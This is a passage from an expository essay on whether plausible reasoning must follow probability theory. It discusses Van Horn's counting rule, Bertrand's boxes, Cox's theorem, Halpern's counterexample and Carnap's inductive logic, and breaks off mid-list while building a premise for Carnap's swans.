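To break only R3, we can make the value depend on n as well as on the ratio m/n. Each idle symbol we count doubles n, so the value has to depend on something that doubling does not change. We can use the odd part of n, which is what remains after dividing n by 2 as often as possible (the odd part of 12 is 3). Let the value of every undecided query be the pair of m/n and the odd part of n. One pair ranks below another only if their odd parts are the same and its ratio is smaller. "Certainly false" ranks below every pair, and "certainly true" above.

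R1 and R2 hold because rewordings and definitions leave the counts unchanged. R4 holds because queries with the same premise have the same odd part. But adding the unrelated three-ticket lottery changes the value of heads on the coin from (1/2, 1) to (1/2, 3), which violates R3. Under this function, heads on the coin and an even number on the die are not comparable, so the proof that all values are comparable depends on R3.

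R3 can fail even when the values are ordinary numbers, which are easy to compare. For example, we can raise m/n to the power of the odd part of n. Heads then has the value 1/2 on its own but 1/8 after we add the lottery, while R1, R2 and R4 still hold.

The function that breaks R2 is an ordinary probability function. Suppose that each symbol is true with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and let A | X be the resulting conditional probability. Reworded statements have the same probability, unrelated symbols have no influence, and every assignment has a positive probability, which is enough for R4. With no information, a has the value 0.9. Now suppose we define s as a. Before the definition, a and s are both true with probability 0.81 and both false with probability 0.01, and the definition rules out the other two cases. The value of a is now 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If we instead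 define s as "not a", the two remaining cases each have probability 0.09, and the value of a falls to one half.

R1, R3 and R4 would still hold if any number strictly between 0 and 1 replaced 0.9. But defining s as "not a" always changes the probability of a to one half, so R2 holds only if the number is one half. Every truth assignment then has the same probability, and the function is the counting rule. The laws of probability alone do not lead to counting, since the function with 0.9 obeys all of them.

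R1 is the easiest requirement to violate without violating the others. Let the value of an undecided query be its ratio together with its length as written, and let one value rank below another only if its ratio is smaller. R2 and R3 hold because definitions and irrelevant premises do not change the query, and R4 holds because it depends only on the ratio. But in the lottery, s3 has length one, while "not s1 and not s2" has length five, counting connectives. These statements are equivalent given the premise but have different values, so R1 fails.

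### Bertrand's boxes

Counting cases has a bad reputation because it is easy to count the wrong ones. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example in 1889, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand's Box Paradox* gives in English. Three identical-looking boxes each have two drawers, with one coin in each drawer. One box contains two gold coins, one contains two silver coins, and one contains one of each. If we choose a box, the probability that it is the mixed one is 1/3. If we then open a drawer, it makes no sense for that probability to rise to 1/2 whichever coin we find. Yet counting the remaining boxes seems to give 1/2, because either coin rules out one of the three.

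Van Horn solves the puzzle by counting. He puts the boxes in a row and supposes that we open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. Let there be one symbol for each of the six drawers, which is true if the drawer holds gold. Of the 64 assignments, 12 fit the description of the boxes, since there are six orders in which the boxes can stand and two ways to arrange the coins in the mixed box. The first drawer of the second box holds gold in six of these:

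| Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|
| gold, gold | gold, silver | silver, silver |
| silver, silver | gold, silver | gold, gold |
| gold, silver | gold, gold | silver, silver |
| silver, gold | gold, gold | silver, silver |
| silver, silver | gold, gold | gold, silver |
| silver, silver | gold, gold | silver, gold |

The other drawer of the second box also holds gold in four of the six cases, so the probability of a second gold coin is 2/3. The probability that the second box is the mixed one is 2/6, or 1/3. It was also 1/3 (4/12) before we opened the drawer, so the observation has not changed it.

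Looking at the second box alone gives a different answer. If we use symbols only for its two drawers and take as our premise that the first holds gold, two assignments remain, and the second drawer holds gold in one of them. The counting rule gives 1/2, which is correct for that premise. But the premise omits what we know about the three boxes together. Without that knowledge, two of the four ways to fill the second box are mixed, so the probability that it is mixed is 1/2 even before we open a drawer.

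R3 does not let us ignore the first and third boxes, even though we are asking only about the second. It applies only to a premise that shares no symbol with the query or the rest of the premise, and the statement that one box is all gold, one all silver and one mixed is about the drawers of the second box as well as the others.

Even if we include the other boxes, we again get 1/2 if we list only the six orders of the boxes and record the observation as "the second box is not the all-silver one". Four orders remain, and the second box is all gold in two of them. This list has no symbols for individual drawers, so we cannot use it to state that we found gold in a particular one. That fact rules out half of the cases in which the second box is mixed and none of those in which it is all gold.

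Bertrand explained that the two remaining possibilities are not equally probable. To show this, he imagined three hundred boxes, a hundred of each kind, with one drawer open in each. We should expect fewer than two hundred gold coins, and a hundred of them must come from the all-gold boxes, so a gold coin comes from an all-gold box more than half of the time. Émile Borel argued more briefly, in a passage Bayesian Spectacles also quotes, that three drawers contain gold and two of them belong to the all-gold box. All three methods give the same answer, but only counting truth assignments avoids deciding in advance which possibilities are equally probable.

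### Laplace's definition as a theorem

The counting rule is close to the oldest definition of probability, which goes back to Gerolamo Cardano in the sixteenth century. The best-known version is in Pierre-Simon Laplace's *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, first published in 1812. Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favorable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, when we have no reason to expect one case over another. He derived the laws of probability from this definition by counting, much as Van Horn does two centuries later. Both derive the product rule by canceling a common count.

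Laplace also handled cases that are not equally possible, by dividing them into smaller ones that are. If a case consists of k of the N equally possible parts, its probability is k/N. The six rows of the box table are such parts. "The second box is all gold" consists of four of them, and "the second box is mixed" consists of the other two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains the traditional objection to the phrase "equally possible" in the definition. Possibility does not come in degrees, so the phrase makes no literal sense, and if it means "equally probable", the definition is circular. The principle of insufficient reason, which Keynes called the "principle of indifference", may only postpone the circularity. We usually have some evidence about each alternative, and the obvious way to call this evidence balanced is to say that it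 makes the alternatives equally probable.

Van Horn defines a possible case as a truth assignment that satisfies the premise, which is a matter of classical logic alone. He drops the notion of "equally possible" because R1 and R2 already imply that the cases count equally. To apply the rule, we only have to list the assignments, without weighing any evidence. Having no reason to favor a case now means having no further information that would split some cases into more parts than others. We do have such information in Bertrand's puzzle.

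This answers the charge of circularity, but it does not tell us how to describe a situation. For Laplace, assessing the cases correctly was "one of the most delicate points" of the subject. In Van Horn's system, the delicate point is whether the premise contains everything relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a coin's edge should count as a third way to land. If the premise states only that exactly one of "heads", "tails" and "edge" is true, the counting rule gives each a probability of 1/3, which is wrong for real coins. We can correct this by adding a formula to the premise that captures what we know about real coins, but that formula may not be easy to write.

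Laplace discusses a mistake that comes from treating unequal cases as equally possible. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), he asks for the probability of throwing heads at least once in two throws. There are four equally possible cases, and three contain heads, so the answer is 3/4. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that heads on the first throw makes a second unnecessary, which leaves only three cases: heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice. Treating these as equally possible gives 2/3. Laplace replied that heads on the first throw has probability 1/2 and the other two cases have 1/4 each. Heads on the first throw covers two of the four cases that arise when the coin is always thrown twice.

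The counting rule can give either d'Alembert's 2/3 or Laplace's 3/4, depending on the premise. Let h1 stand for "the first throw is heads" and h2 for "there is a second throw, and it is heads". If the premise is only "not both h1 and h2", three assignments satisfy it and two of them contain heads, which gives 2/3. To get 3/4, we can introduce a symbol c for "the second throw is heads, or would be if it took place", and add to the premise that h2 is true exactly when c is true and h1 is false. The case in which h1 is true then splits into two, one with c true and one with c false, while the other two cases stay single. Four assignments satisfy the new premise, and three contain heads.

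R2 does not rule out this change, because the defined symbol, h2, already occurs in the premise. A defender of the counting rule can fairly reply that d'Alembert's premise omits something we know about coins, namely that the second throw has two possible results that do not depend on the first. But we needed our knowledge of coins to see which premise was incomplete, because the theorem by itself does not show when we have left something out.

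## Cox and Jaynes: requirements on how plausibilities combine

The older approach to plausible reasoning starts with the kind of rule that Van Horn avoids, one that gives the plausibility of a compound statement in terms of simpler plausibilities. In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B. He left the two functions unspecified and argued that, apart from the choice of scale, classical logic requires them to be the ones used in probability theory. Others later tightened the argument, and all the versions are called Cox's theorem. Jaynes made it the basis of his view that probability theory is extended logic.

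### The five requirements

Van Horn summarizes a modern version of Cox's assumptions as C1 to C5. Let t be the value of a certainly true statement and f the value of a certainly false one.

- C1. Every plausibility A | X is a real number.
- C2. Logically equivalent queries have the same value given the same premise, and no query has a higher value than a tautology (a statement that is true under every truth assignment).
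- C3. For every satisfiable X, the value of "not A" given X is S(A | X). The function S never rises when its argument rises.
- C4. Consider the value of A1 given X, that of A2 given "A1 and X", and that of A3 given "A1 and A2 and X". By choosing the statements and the premise suitably, we can bring these three values as close as we like to any three numbers between f and t.
- C5. For every satisfiable X, the value of "A and B" given X is F(x, y), where x is the value of A given "B and X" and y is the value of B given X. The function F is continuous, and it rises strictly when either argument rises, as long as neither is f.

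C2 comes directly from classical logic, and Van Horn's R1 includes a variant of it. The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects even to C2, because it assumes that "A or not A" always holds. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, he denies that the theorem makes probability the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

C3 and C5 have a weaker counterpart in classical logic. Entailment sorts queries into certainly true, certainly false and undecided. The class of A determines the class of "not A", and the classes of B and of A given B together determine the class of "A and B". So the three-valued function that was too coarse for the lottery has an S and an F. If we write certainly false, undecided and certainly true as 0, 1/2 and 1, then S(x) is 1 − x and F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y.

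This F violates C5 only because it is not strictly increasing. If B is undecided and A goes from undecided to certain given B, "A and B" stays at 1/2. Classical logic therefore supports the claim that such functions exist, but not that they exist on a finer scale or that increasing an argument must always increase the result. C1 and C4 have no classical counterpart, because entailment does not rank s1 against s2 and three values cannot come close to every number between 0 and 1.

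Jaynes set out his requirements, which he called desiderata, as design rules for an imaginary robot that reasons. Terenin and Draper (2015) list them in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*. The robot must represent plausibility by real numbers. Its reasoning must agree with common sense, so that a value rises when the statement becomes more credible, and small changes in the statements produce small changes in the values. It must also be consistent, which means that the order in which it considers propositions makes no difference, that it ignores nothing it knows, and that it assigns the same values whenever it knows the same things. The first requirement is C1, and the others motivate C2, C3 and C5. None of them amounts to C4, and this omission later caused trouble.

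### Why these two functions

C3 is motivated by the idea that A and "not A" are opposite answers to the same question, so information that makes us surer that A is true should not also make us surer that A is false. If the plausibilities of A and "not A" can vary separately, we need two numbers to describe uncertainty about A, as in alternatives to probability such as Glenn Shafer's belief functions.

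C5 needs a longer defense, since it is not obvious what the plausibility of "A and B" should depend on. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, considers combinations of four natural ingredients: the values of A, of B, of A given B, and of B given A. There are fifteen non-empty combinations, but only nine are really different, because "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A". Five of the nine fail. For example, the value of A given B is not enough by itself, because when A and B are the same statement it is always t, however implausible A is. The separate values of A and B are not enough either, because for a fair coin "heads and heads" would then get the same value as "heads and not heads".

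Four options remain, and Van Horn concedes that there is no completely compelling reason to choose one over the others. C5 uses the simplest, and the other three only add arguments to it. Jaynes justified the simplest option intuitively: for "A and B" to be true, B has to be true, and A has to be true as well. If B is false, the plausibility of A doesn't matter, so the value of B and the value of A given B should be enough to determine the value of "A and B".

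### From "and" to multiplication

The derivation starts by grouping "A and B and C" in two ways. Let z be the value of C given X, y the value of B given "C and X", and x the value of A given "B and C and X".

1. We first read the statement as "A and (B and C)". The value of "B and C" is F(y, z). We combine it with x, the value of A given "B and C", and get F(x, F(y, z)).
2. We then read it as "(A and B) and C". Given C, the value of "A and B" is F(x, y). We combine it with z and get F(F(x, y), z).
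3. The two readings are equivalent, so by C2 they have the same value: F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

This is the associativity equation. The argument so far proves it only for triples of values that some chain of statements has. By C4, there are such triples as close as we like to any triple in the range. Since F is continuous, the equation holds for all of them.

János Aczél proved that if a continuous, strictly increasing F satisfies this equation on an interval, there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g such that g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). If we define a new scale by w(x) = e^(g(x)), the sum becomes a product, which gives the product rule: w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y).

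An F that doesn't look like multiplication can still be multiplication on another scale. Suppose a forecaster rates statements from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) and uses the rule F(x, y) = (x + y + xy − 1)/2. For a die roll, the forecaster rates "the result is even" at 0 and, given that it is even, rates "the result is at most 4" at 1/3. The rule gives the conjunction a rating of −1/3. If we convert each rating v to (1 + v)/2, the ratings 0, 1/3 and −1/3 become 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3, and 1/3 is the product of 1/2 and 2/3.

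The values at the ends of the scale are also fixed. Adding a tautology to A with "and" changes nothing, so w(t) must be 1. If w(f) were positive, say 0.25, then by C4 we could find a statement with a w-value of 0.4 and a second one with the same value given the first. Their conjunction would have the value 0.16, making it less plausible than a certain falsehood, which is impossible, so w(f) must be 0.

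Taking the smaller of the two values is also continuous and satisfies the associativity equation. Only the strictness in C5 rules it out. No change of scale turns it into multiplication, because the smaller of x and x is x, while a number equals its own square only if it is 0 or 1. Van Horn notes that without strictness, systems other than probability theory meet the requirements.

### From "not" to the sum rule

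S falls continuously from one end of the w scale to the other, so it leaves some value unchanged. We raise all the w-values to the power that turns this value into 1/2, and call the new values p. Raising to a power preserves the product rule, so p obeys it too. We continue to write S for the negation function on the new scale.

We can now calculate the value of "B and not A" in two ways. Let y be the value of B and x the value of "A and B".

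1. By the product rule, A given B has the value x/y, so "not A" given B has the value S(x/y). Multiplying by the value of B gives y × S(x/y).
2. "Not both A and B" has the value S(x). If it is true, then either B is false, or B is true and A is false. Given "not both", "not B" has the value S(y)/S(x), again by the product rule. The remaining possibility, "B and not A", therefore has the value S(S(y)/S(x)), and we multiply this by S(x).

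The results have to agree, so y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)). Negating a statement twice must also return its original value, so S(S(x)) = x. The mathematician Jeff Paris proved that the only continuous, strictly decreasing function that meets both conditions and leaves 1/2 unchanged is S(x) = 1 − x. The values of A and "not A" therefore add to 1, and the addition rule for mutually exclusive statements follows from this and the product rule.

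With the die, let A be "the result is at most 4" and B "the result is even". Then "B and not A" means that the result is 6. The first calculation gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In the second, "not both" has the value 2/3 and allows four results, of which only 6 is even, so we get 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

### What the theorem leaves free

Cox's theorem determines how probabilities combine but not the starting probabilities. The counting rule and the function that makes every symbol true with probability 0.9 both meet all five of Cox's requirements, though the second breaks R2. For the second function, S is 1 − x, F is multiplication, and the values of long formulas with many symbols come close to any number between 0 and 1. In the three-ticket lottery, Cox's theorem allows the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 as well as 1/3 for each ticket, while the counting rule allows only 1/3 each.

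The two approaches also treat premises differently. In his 2003 account, Van Horn lets X be a "state of information", which may include soft information that proves nothing but still affects plausibilities. The gambler's tip about ticket 1 can then count even if nobody can write it as a formula. But if the content of X is left open, we cannot derive the plausibilities from X by logic alone. Van Horn treats the choice of starting probabilities as a separate issue. Jaynes dealt with it partly by looking for changes to a problem that leave our knowledge unchanged, and partly by choosing the most noncommittal distribution that agrees with what we know (the principle of maximum entropy).

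The computer scientist Ernest Davis considers this freedom a reason not to expect too much from such theorems. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Davis (2013) argues that they establish that some probabilistic model exists, but not that a useful one does. Someone who accepts C1 to C5 and wants to know how plausible rain is tomorrow learns only that the answer must be consistent with other answers.

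### Halpern's counterexample

C4 looks like a technicality, and many presentations of Cox's theorem omitted it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern demonstrated in 1999 that the theorem can fail without it. Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* describes a situation with only twelve possible cases, in four groups of three. Each case has a weight:

| Group | First case | Second case | Third case | Unit |
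|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 10¹⁸ |

The plausibility of a statement is the share of the weight, among the cases that the premise allows, that belongs to cases where the statement is true. This is ordinary probability, but Halpern adds one exception. When the premise allows all three cases in group 4, he moves a tiny weight δ, measured in that group's unit, from the first case to the second. Otherwise, the original weights apply.

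Each group now fixes one value of F. In group 1, the first case has 3/5 of the weight of the first two cases, which together have 5/11 of the group's weight. The first case has 3/11 of the group's weight, so F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11. The other groups give:

- Group 2: F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19.
- Group 3: F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.
- Group 4: F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

With x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, one side of the associativity equation is F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 and the other is F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. F is therefore not associative. Since multiplication is associative, no change of scale can turn F into multiplication.

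The example meets every requirement except C4, which must fail in any finite situation because there are only finitely many triples of values. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, and the values of mutually exclusive statements add. Halpern proves that F can be strictly increasing and infinitely differentiable. No contradiction arises among the twelve cases because no single chain of statements has the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in succession.

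In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), Halpern considered ways to repair the theorem and found none of them natural. C4 did not seem reasonable to him, especially since many situations of practical interest are finite. He also corrected his earlier claim that Cox had overlooked the problem, because Paul Snow had pointed out that Cox explicitly assumed the associativity equation for all numbers. Halpern thought this made matters worse. An associative F with continuous second derivatives is multiplication on some scale, whatever plausibility may be, so the assumption already supplies much of the conclusion. Cox also had to assume that the equation for S holds for all numbers, and Halpern found this assumption discussed only in Paris's work.

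Two other repairs keep C4 but satisfy it by going beyond the original problem. We could add infinitely many tosses of a fair coin to the twelve cases, but then we would have to judge events that never interested us. Or we could require a single plausibility function, with the same S and F, for a whole family of finite problems. Halpern called this perhaps the most reasonable option, but objected that it rules out any notion of belief with only finitely many grades. He did not suggest abandoning probability, because he thought it had many other justifications.

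### One function for all problems

Van Horn replied to Halpern in 2003 by defending the demand that a single function F apply in every domain. He argued that a logic that works in only one domain would be of little value, and that mathematics could hardly have progressed if every new subject had needed new rules of logic. An ordinary lottery with nineteen tickets illustrates this reply. One of tickets 1 to 11 wins with probability 11/19. Given that, one of tickets 1 to 5 wins with probability 5/11, and given that, one of tickets 1 to 3 wins with probability 3/5. Halpern's twelve cases lack this chain. If the same F applies to the lottery, F(3/5, 5/19) must be 3/19, which excludes Halpern's function.

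Van Horn also replied that even a single finite problem can involve infinitely many plausibility values, because our information about it can vary continuously. Suppose we know only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right triangle. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller relative to its width. Van Horn says this plausibility approaches certainty, but if plausibility is proportional to length, it approaches one half, because the sloping side of a tall triangle is nearly as long as the vertical one. His argument needs only the smooth rise. Halpern could answer that someone who has fixed the information in advance does not need this continuum of values.

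The 2017 theorem depends on the same idea. It does not assume C4, but it assumes one function and an infinite supply of symbols. There are therefore lotteries of every size, and their values come as close as we like to any number between 0 and 1. A critic who insists on a separate function for each finite problem can reject both theorems for the same reason.

Clayton and Waddington's 2017 paper lies between the two. According to Van Horn, they replaced some of Cox's assumptions with more intuitive ones and proved C4 and the strictness of F as theorems. They also derived the counting definition of probability as a theorem for situations they called N-urns, such as a lottery with N tickets. Most of the proof was complete once they had justified their version of Cox's requirements, and they had no functional equations to solve. But they needed eleven assumptions. Van Horn cut these to four by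 replacing one with R2 and R3, and by turning every problem into a lottery, whereas Clayton and Waddington had covered only some problems.

### Repeating the experiment

Terenin and Draper object that most correct proofs of Cox's theorem do not apply even to a roll of two dice, since a finite problem cannot satisfy C4. They replace C4 with the axiom that if a plausibility function meets their other axioms for one experiment, it must also meet them for two runs of that experiment, where F combines a value from the first run with one from the second.

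Repeating Halpern's experiment supplies the missing chains. With three runs, we can take a statement with the value 3/5 from the first, one with 5/11 from the second and one with 11/19 from the third. Their conjunction must have a single value, but Halpern's F gives two. Repetition also produces new values, because the more times in a row we require an uncertain outcome, the less plausible it becomes. These values approach f, and those of the negations approach t.

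Terenin and Draper derive, rather than assume, that F is continuous and strictly increasing. They use an axiom about infinite sequences of ever weaker statements, which requires the values of the statements to approach the value of their limit. In a finite problem, any such sequence soon stops changing, so the axiom has almost no effect. The three-valued function satisfies all their axioms for the three-ticket lottery. Its F takes the smaller value, which also works for two runs, because "A in the first run and B in the second" is certain if both parts are certain, impossible if either is impossible, and otherwise undecided. But s1 and "s1 or s2" have the same value, so no change of scale turns these values into probabilities. The repetition axiom can replace C4, but strictness must still be assumed, as in C5.

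Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, extends the idea to a wider class of experiments, including those of quantum physics, where the usual laws for combining "and" with "or" can fail. He constructs the set of statements we can make about such an experiment when we repeat it any number of times. He is more cautious than Terenin and Draper about Cox's theorem, and writes only that C4 is more likely to hold when the experiment is repeated indefinitely. A version of the theorem for these experiments is still in progress.

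### Plausible values for quantities

Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, assume neither C4 nor continuity. They assign plausible values to unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, and treat a statement as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false. Their main axiom is that if the plausible value of x is v, then the plausible value of ax + b is av + b. For example, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit converts its plausible value in the same way.

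The sum rule follows because "not A" is the quantity 1 − A. The product rule can be derived from a contract that pays x dollars if B is true and nothing otherwise. By a further axiom, the plausible value of this payment depends only on r, the plausible value of x given B. Replacing x with a fixed payment of r dollars therefore doesn't change the value of the contract. The new contract pays r times the quantity B, so by the main axiom its value is r times the value of B. If x is a statement A, the value of "A and B" is therefore the value of A given B times the value of B.

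Halpern's function fails here because, in group 4, the first case has the value 3/5 given the first two, and the first two have the value 5/19. The product is 3/19, not (3 − δ)/19. In an earlier paper, *The Cox Theorem* (2006), Dupré and Tipler described Halpern's construction as two slightly different probability distributions joined unnaturally.

They regard the triviality of their proof as a great advantage, but it requires an axiom about numerical quantities that has no counterpart in propositional logic. A person who has only statements and no quantities to rescale has little reason to accept that axiom. The physicist Ariel Caticha returned to logic to answer critics of Cox. In *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009), he derives the sum and product rules as the only consistent ways, up to a change of scale, to represent "or" and "and" by operations on numbers.

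### Norton's charge of circularity

The philosopher of science John Norton rejects all proofs of this kind. In *Why Not Bayes*, a draft chapter of a book on induction, he argues that the premises of a deductive proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion. A proof that plausibilities must be probabilities therefore assumes that conclusion or something stronger, so we might as well assume it from the start. Justifying the premises would require new premises, which need justifying in turn.

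Norton is right about the strength of C1 to C5. A probability function whose values satisfy C4 also meets the other four requirements, so together they amount to probability theory on some scale plus C4. But the premises of any valid proof are together at least as strong as its conclusion, and that does not make proofs useless. No single premise has to contain the conclusion. Dropping strictness allows the rule of taking the smaller value, and dropping C4 allows Halpern's function. A doubter can see from the theorem which premises they could reject, which they could not do if probability were simply assumed.

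The charge fits some versions better than others. It fits Cox's own assumption that F is associative for all numbers, for the reason Halpern gave. In Dupré and Tipler's system, the sum rule is a special case of the axiom about units, but the product rule is not. For example, if we use the median as the plausible value, it follows a change of units but can violate the product rule. In a lottery with five equally likely tickets, let B be "one of tickets 1 to 3 wins" and A be "ticket 1 or 2 wins". Given B, A is true in two of three cases, so its median is 1. The product rule then requires "A and B" to have the same median as B. But B is true in three of five cases and "A and B" in only two, so their medians are 1 and 0.

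Norton's regress is a more serious problem. Jaynes defended C1 by arguing that his robot's brain must work by some definite physical process, but a machine can just as easily store pairs of numbers, or labels without a complete ranking. Van Horn defended C1 in 2003 as the simplest option, and admitted that he could not make a compelling case for every requirement. His later requirements are better defended because each copies a property of entailment, but they still depend on the premise that credibility should resemble entailment in these respects, which classical logic cannot prove. By Norton's principle, R1 to R4 must also be stronger than Cox's requirements, since they determine the probabilities themselves as well as the rules for combining them.

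Norton would also reject the single function that excludes Halpern's example. He holds that no rules of induction apply everywhere. Any inductive logic restricts what can happen beyond what consistency requires, so the facts of a domain determine which logic suits it. He considers probability an excellent tool wherever the facts support it. As a warning, he cites the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's answer to why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world is empty and infinitely many are not, so if we spread probability roughly evenly over them, an empty world has probability zero. Norton objects that such a strong conclusion cannot follow from so little information.

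The counting rule leads to much the same result. Suppose each of ten symbols states that a different possible object exists, and no premise connects them. The probability that none of the objects exists is then 1 in 1,024, and it halves with each further object. Van Horn answers that any connection we know of belongs in the premise. But Norton's objection concerns cases where we know of no connection and also have no evidence that the statements are unconnected. The counting rule gives the same probability whether we know the statements are unconnected or don't know either way, unless we can express the difference in a formula.

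## Carnap's objection: a logic should learn from experience

Ludwig Wittgenstein stated the counting rule in 1921, in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*. He called the truth assignments that make a proposition true its "truth-grounds". Under proposition 5.15, the probability of s given r is the number of truth-grounds shared by r and s, divided by the number of truth-grounds of r. Logical certainty is a limiting case with probability 1. Given one elementary proposition (a propositional symbol), any other has probability 1/2.

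This last consequence, that past sunrises do not affect the probability of the next one, fits Wittgenstein's view of induction. He held that we cannot infer one elementary proposition from another, or future events from present ones. He thought that induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones, consists of assuming the simplest law that fits our experience. In his view this practice had a psychological foundation but no logical one, and he described the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow as a hypothesis.

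In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected the rule because it does not allow learning from experience. He credited the rule to Wittgenstein in a footnote and remarked that Wittgenstein had not examined its consequences.

### A hundred positive cases

Carnap wanted a logic that assigns a degree of confirmation to a hypothesis on given evidence, which he thought of as partial entailment. His languages have names for individuals, and predicates for their properties. A state description specifies which properties each individual has, so it corresponds to a truth assignment. We give each state description a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The degree of confirmation is the total weight of the state descriptions that fit both the evidence and the hypothesis, divided by the total weight of those that fit the evidence.

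Every choice of weights obeys the laws of probability, so the laws determine the degree of confirmation only in special cases, where it is 0 or 1. Carnap called a theory limited to these laws "quite useless for application". We therefore need a reason to choose particular weights.

Equal weights are the simplest choice, and they give the counting rule. Suppose there are 101 swans and one property, being white, and we have seen 100 swans, all white. Only two of the 2¹⁰¹ state descriptions fit this evidence, and the last swan is white in one of them, so the probability that it is white is 1/2. Two state descriptions would also remain if 50 of the 100 swans had been white, or none, so the answer would still be 1/2. Carnap wrote that to adopt this rule would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

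### Carnap's alternative

Carnap proposed a different function, which he called c*. It gives equal weight to each possible *number* of white swans, then divides that weight equally among the state descriptions with that number. For two swans, the weights are:

| State description | White swans | Counting rule | c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are white | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only swan 1 is white | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
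| Only swan 2 is white | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Neither is white | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Before we see any swans, both functions give probability 1/2 to "swan 2 is white". If swan 1 is white, the first two rows remain. The counting rule still gives 1/2, but c* gives (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. After k swans, all white, c* gives probability (k+1)/(k+2) that the next one is white, which is 11/12 at k = 10. If only m of the k swans were white, the probability is (m+1)/(k+2).

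This is Laplace's rule of succession, but Laplace applied it to every property, which leads to contradictions. If swans can be white or not and large or small, there are four combinations, and they cannot all start with probability 1/2. Under c*, each combination starts at 1/4, and "white or large" starts at 3/4 because it covers three of them.

Carnap did not claim that logic alone requires c*. He thought there were compelling reasons to treat all individuals alike, but both functions in the table do that. He rejected the principle of indifference as contradictory, so he could not use it to justify equal weights for the possible numbers of white swans. He admitted that the simplicity of c* was not a sufficient reason either, and that only its consequences could justify it.

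He later replaced c* with a family of functions that depend on a positive number λ. With one property, the probability that the next swan is white is (m + λ/2)/(k + λ), as if we had already seen λ extra swans, half of them white. Setting λ to 2 gives c*. After ten white swans out of ten, λ = 10 gives 3/4 and λ = 100 gives 6/11. The values approach the counting rule's 1/2 as λ grows, and the observed frequency as λ shrinks towards 0. Using the observed frequency itself would make a fourth white swan certain after three white swans out of three, a result Carnap had already called "hardly acceptable" in 1945.

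Van Horn sees the free parameter λ as a failure, because Carnap had hoped that the meanings of the words in a language would determine a single confirmation function. Carnap may not have seen it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he treated a confirmation function as part of a linguistic framework that scientists adopt, and as a priori only relative to their theory. Choosing λ is then like choosing a language, which Carnap thought we could do on practical grounds.

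### Which requirements c* breaks

Let xn stand for "swan n is white". Under c*, x11 has probability 1/2 with no information and 11/12 given x1 to x10. The ten added statements share no symbol with x11, so Van Horn concludes that c* violates R3.

R1 and R2 rule out Carnap's kind of learning even without R3, so rejecting R3 as too strong would not be enough to defend Carnap. Since "r or not r" is always true, x1 is equivalent to "x1 if and only if (r or not r)", which has the form of a definition of x1. If x1 is new, then by R2 adding the definition leaves the value of x2 unchanged, and by R1 we can write the definition simply as x1. Learning that swan 1 is white therefore cannot affect x2. The same argument works for ten swans. Since c* is a conditional probability and satisfies R1, it must violate R2 too.

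Treating an observation as a definition seems odd, because a definition gives meaning to a symbol that had none, whereas x1 already has a meaning when we report that a swan is white. But Van Horn's plausibility function does not depend on what symbols mean, so it treats the two alike. Classical entailment does too, since x1 entails nothing about x2 either way.

The disagreement is partly about what is lost when we translate sentences into propositional logic. "Swan 1 is white" and "swan 2 is white" share the word "white", but the symbols x1 and x2 have nothing in common. This loss doesn't affect deduction, but Carnap thought it matters for induction and insisted on a confirmation function that depends on what sentences mean. Van Horn holds that if the shared word matters, we have to state how in the premise.

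### Putting the connection in the premise

Van Horn argues that the counting rule fails to learn in Carnap's example only because Carnap left background knowledge out of the evidence. Carnap's evidence consists of reports of observations. Even for something like a die, where exactly one of six results must occur, he preferred to change the definition of a state description rather than add this fact to the evidence. Jaynes had similarly complained that Carnap was looking for one general rule of induction, even though "different inductive rules correspond to different prior information".

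If we have good reason to believe that a coin is fair, ten heads in a row should hardly change our expectations. But if we know that the coin comes from a trick shop and is biased one way or the other, the same ten heads should change them a great deal. A rule that uses only the ten heads therefore can't be right for both coins.

To reproduce c*, we need a premise according to which the swans have a common but unknown frequency of being white. Van Horn builds one from ordinary propositional formulas and symbols for things we do not observe. We choose a whole number K and introduce K + 1 hypotheses, h0 to hK, where hk means that the frequency is k/K. We also suppose that each swan is in one of K hidden states, numbered from 1 to K. The premise then consists of three kinds of formula:

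- Exactly one of the hypotheses h0 to hK is true.
- Each swan is in exactly one of its K hidden states.
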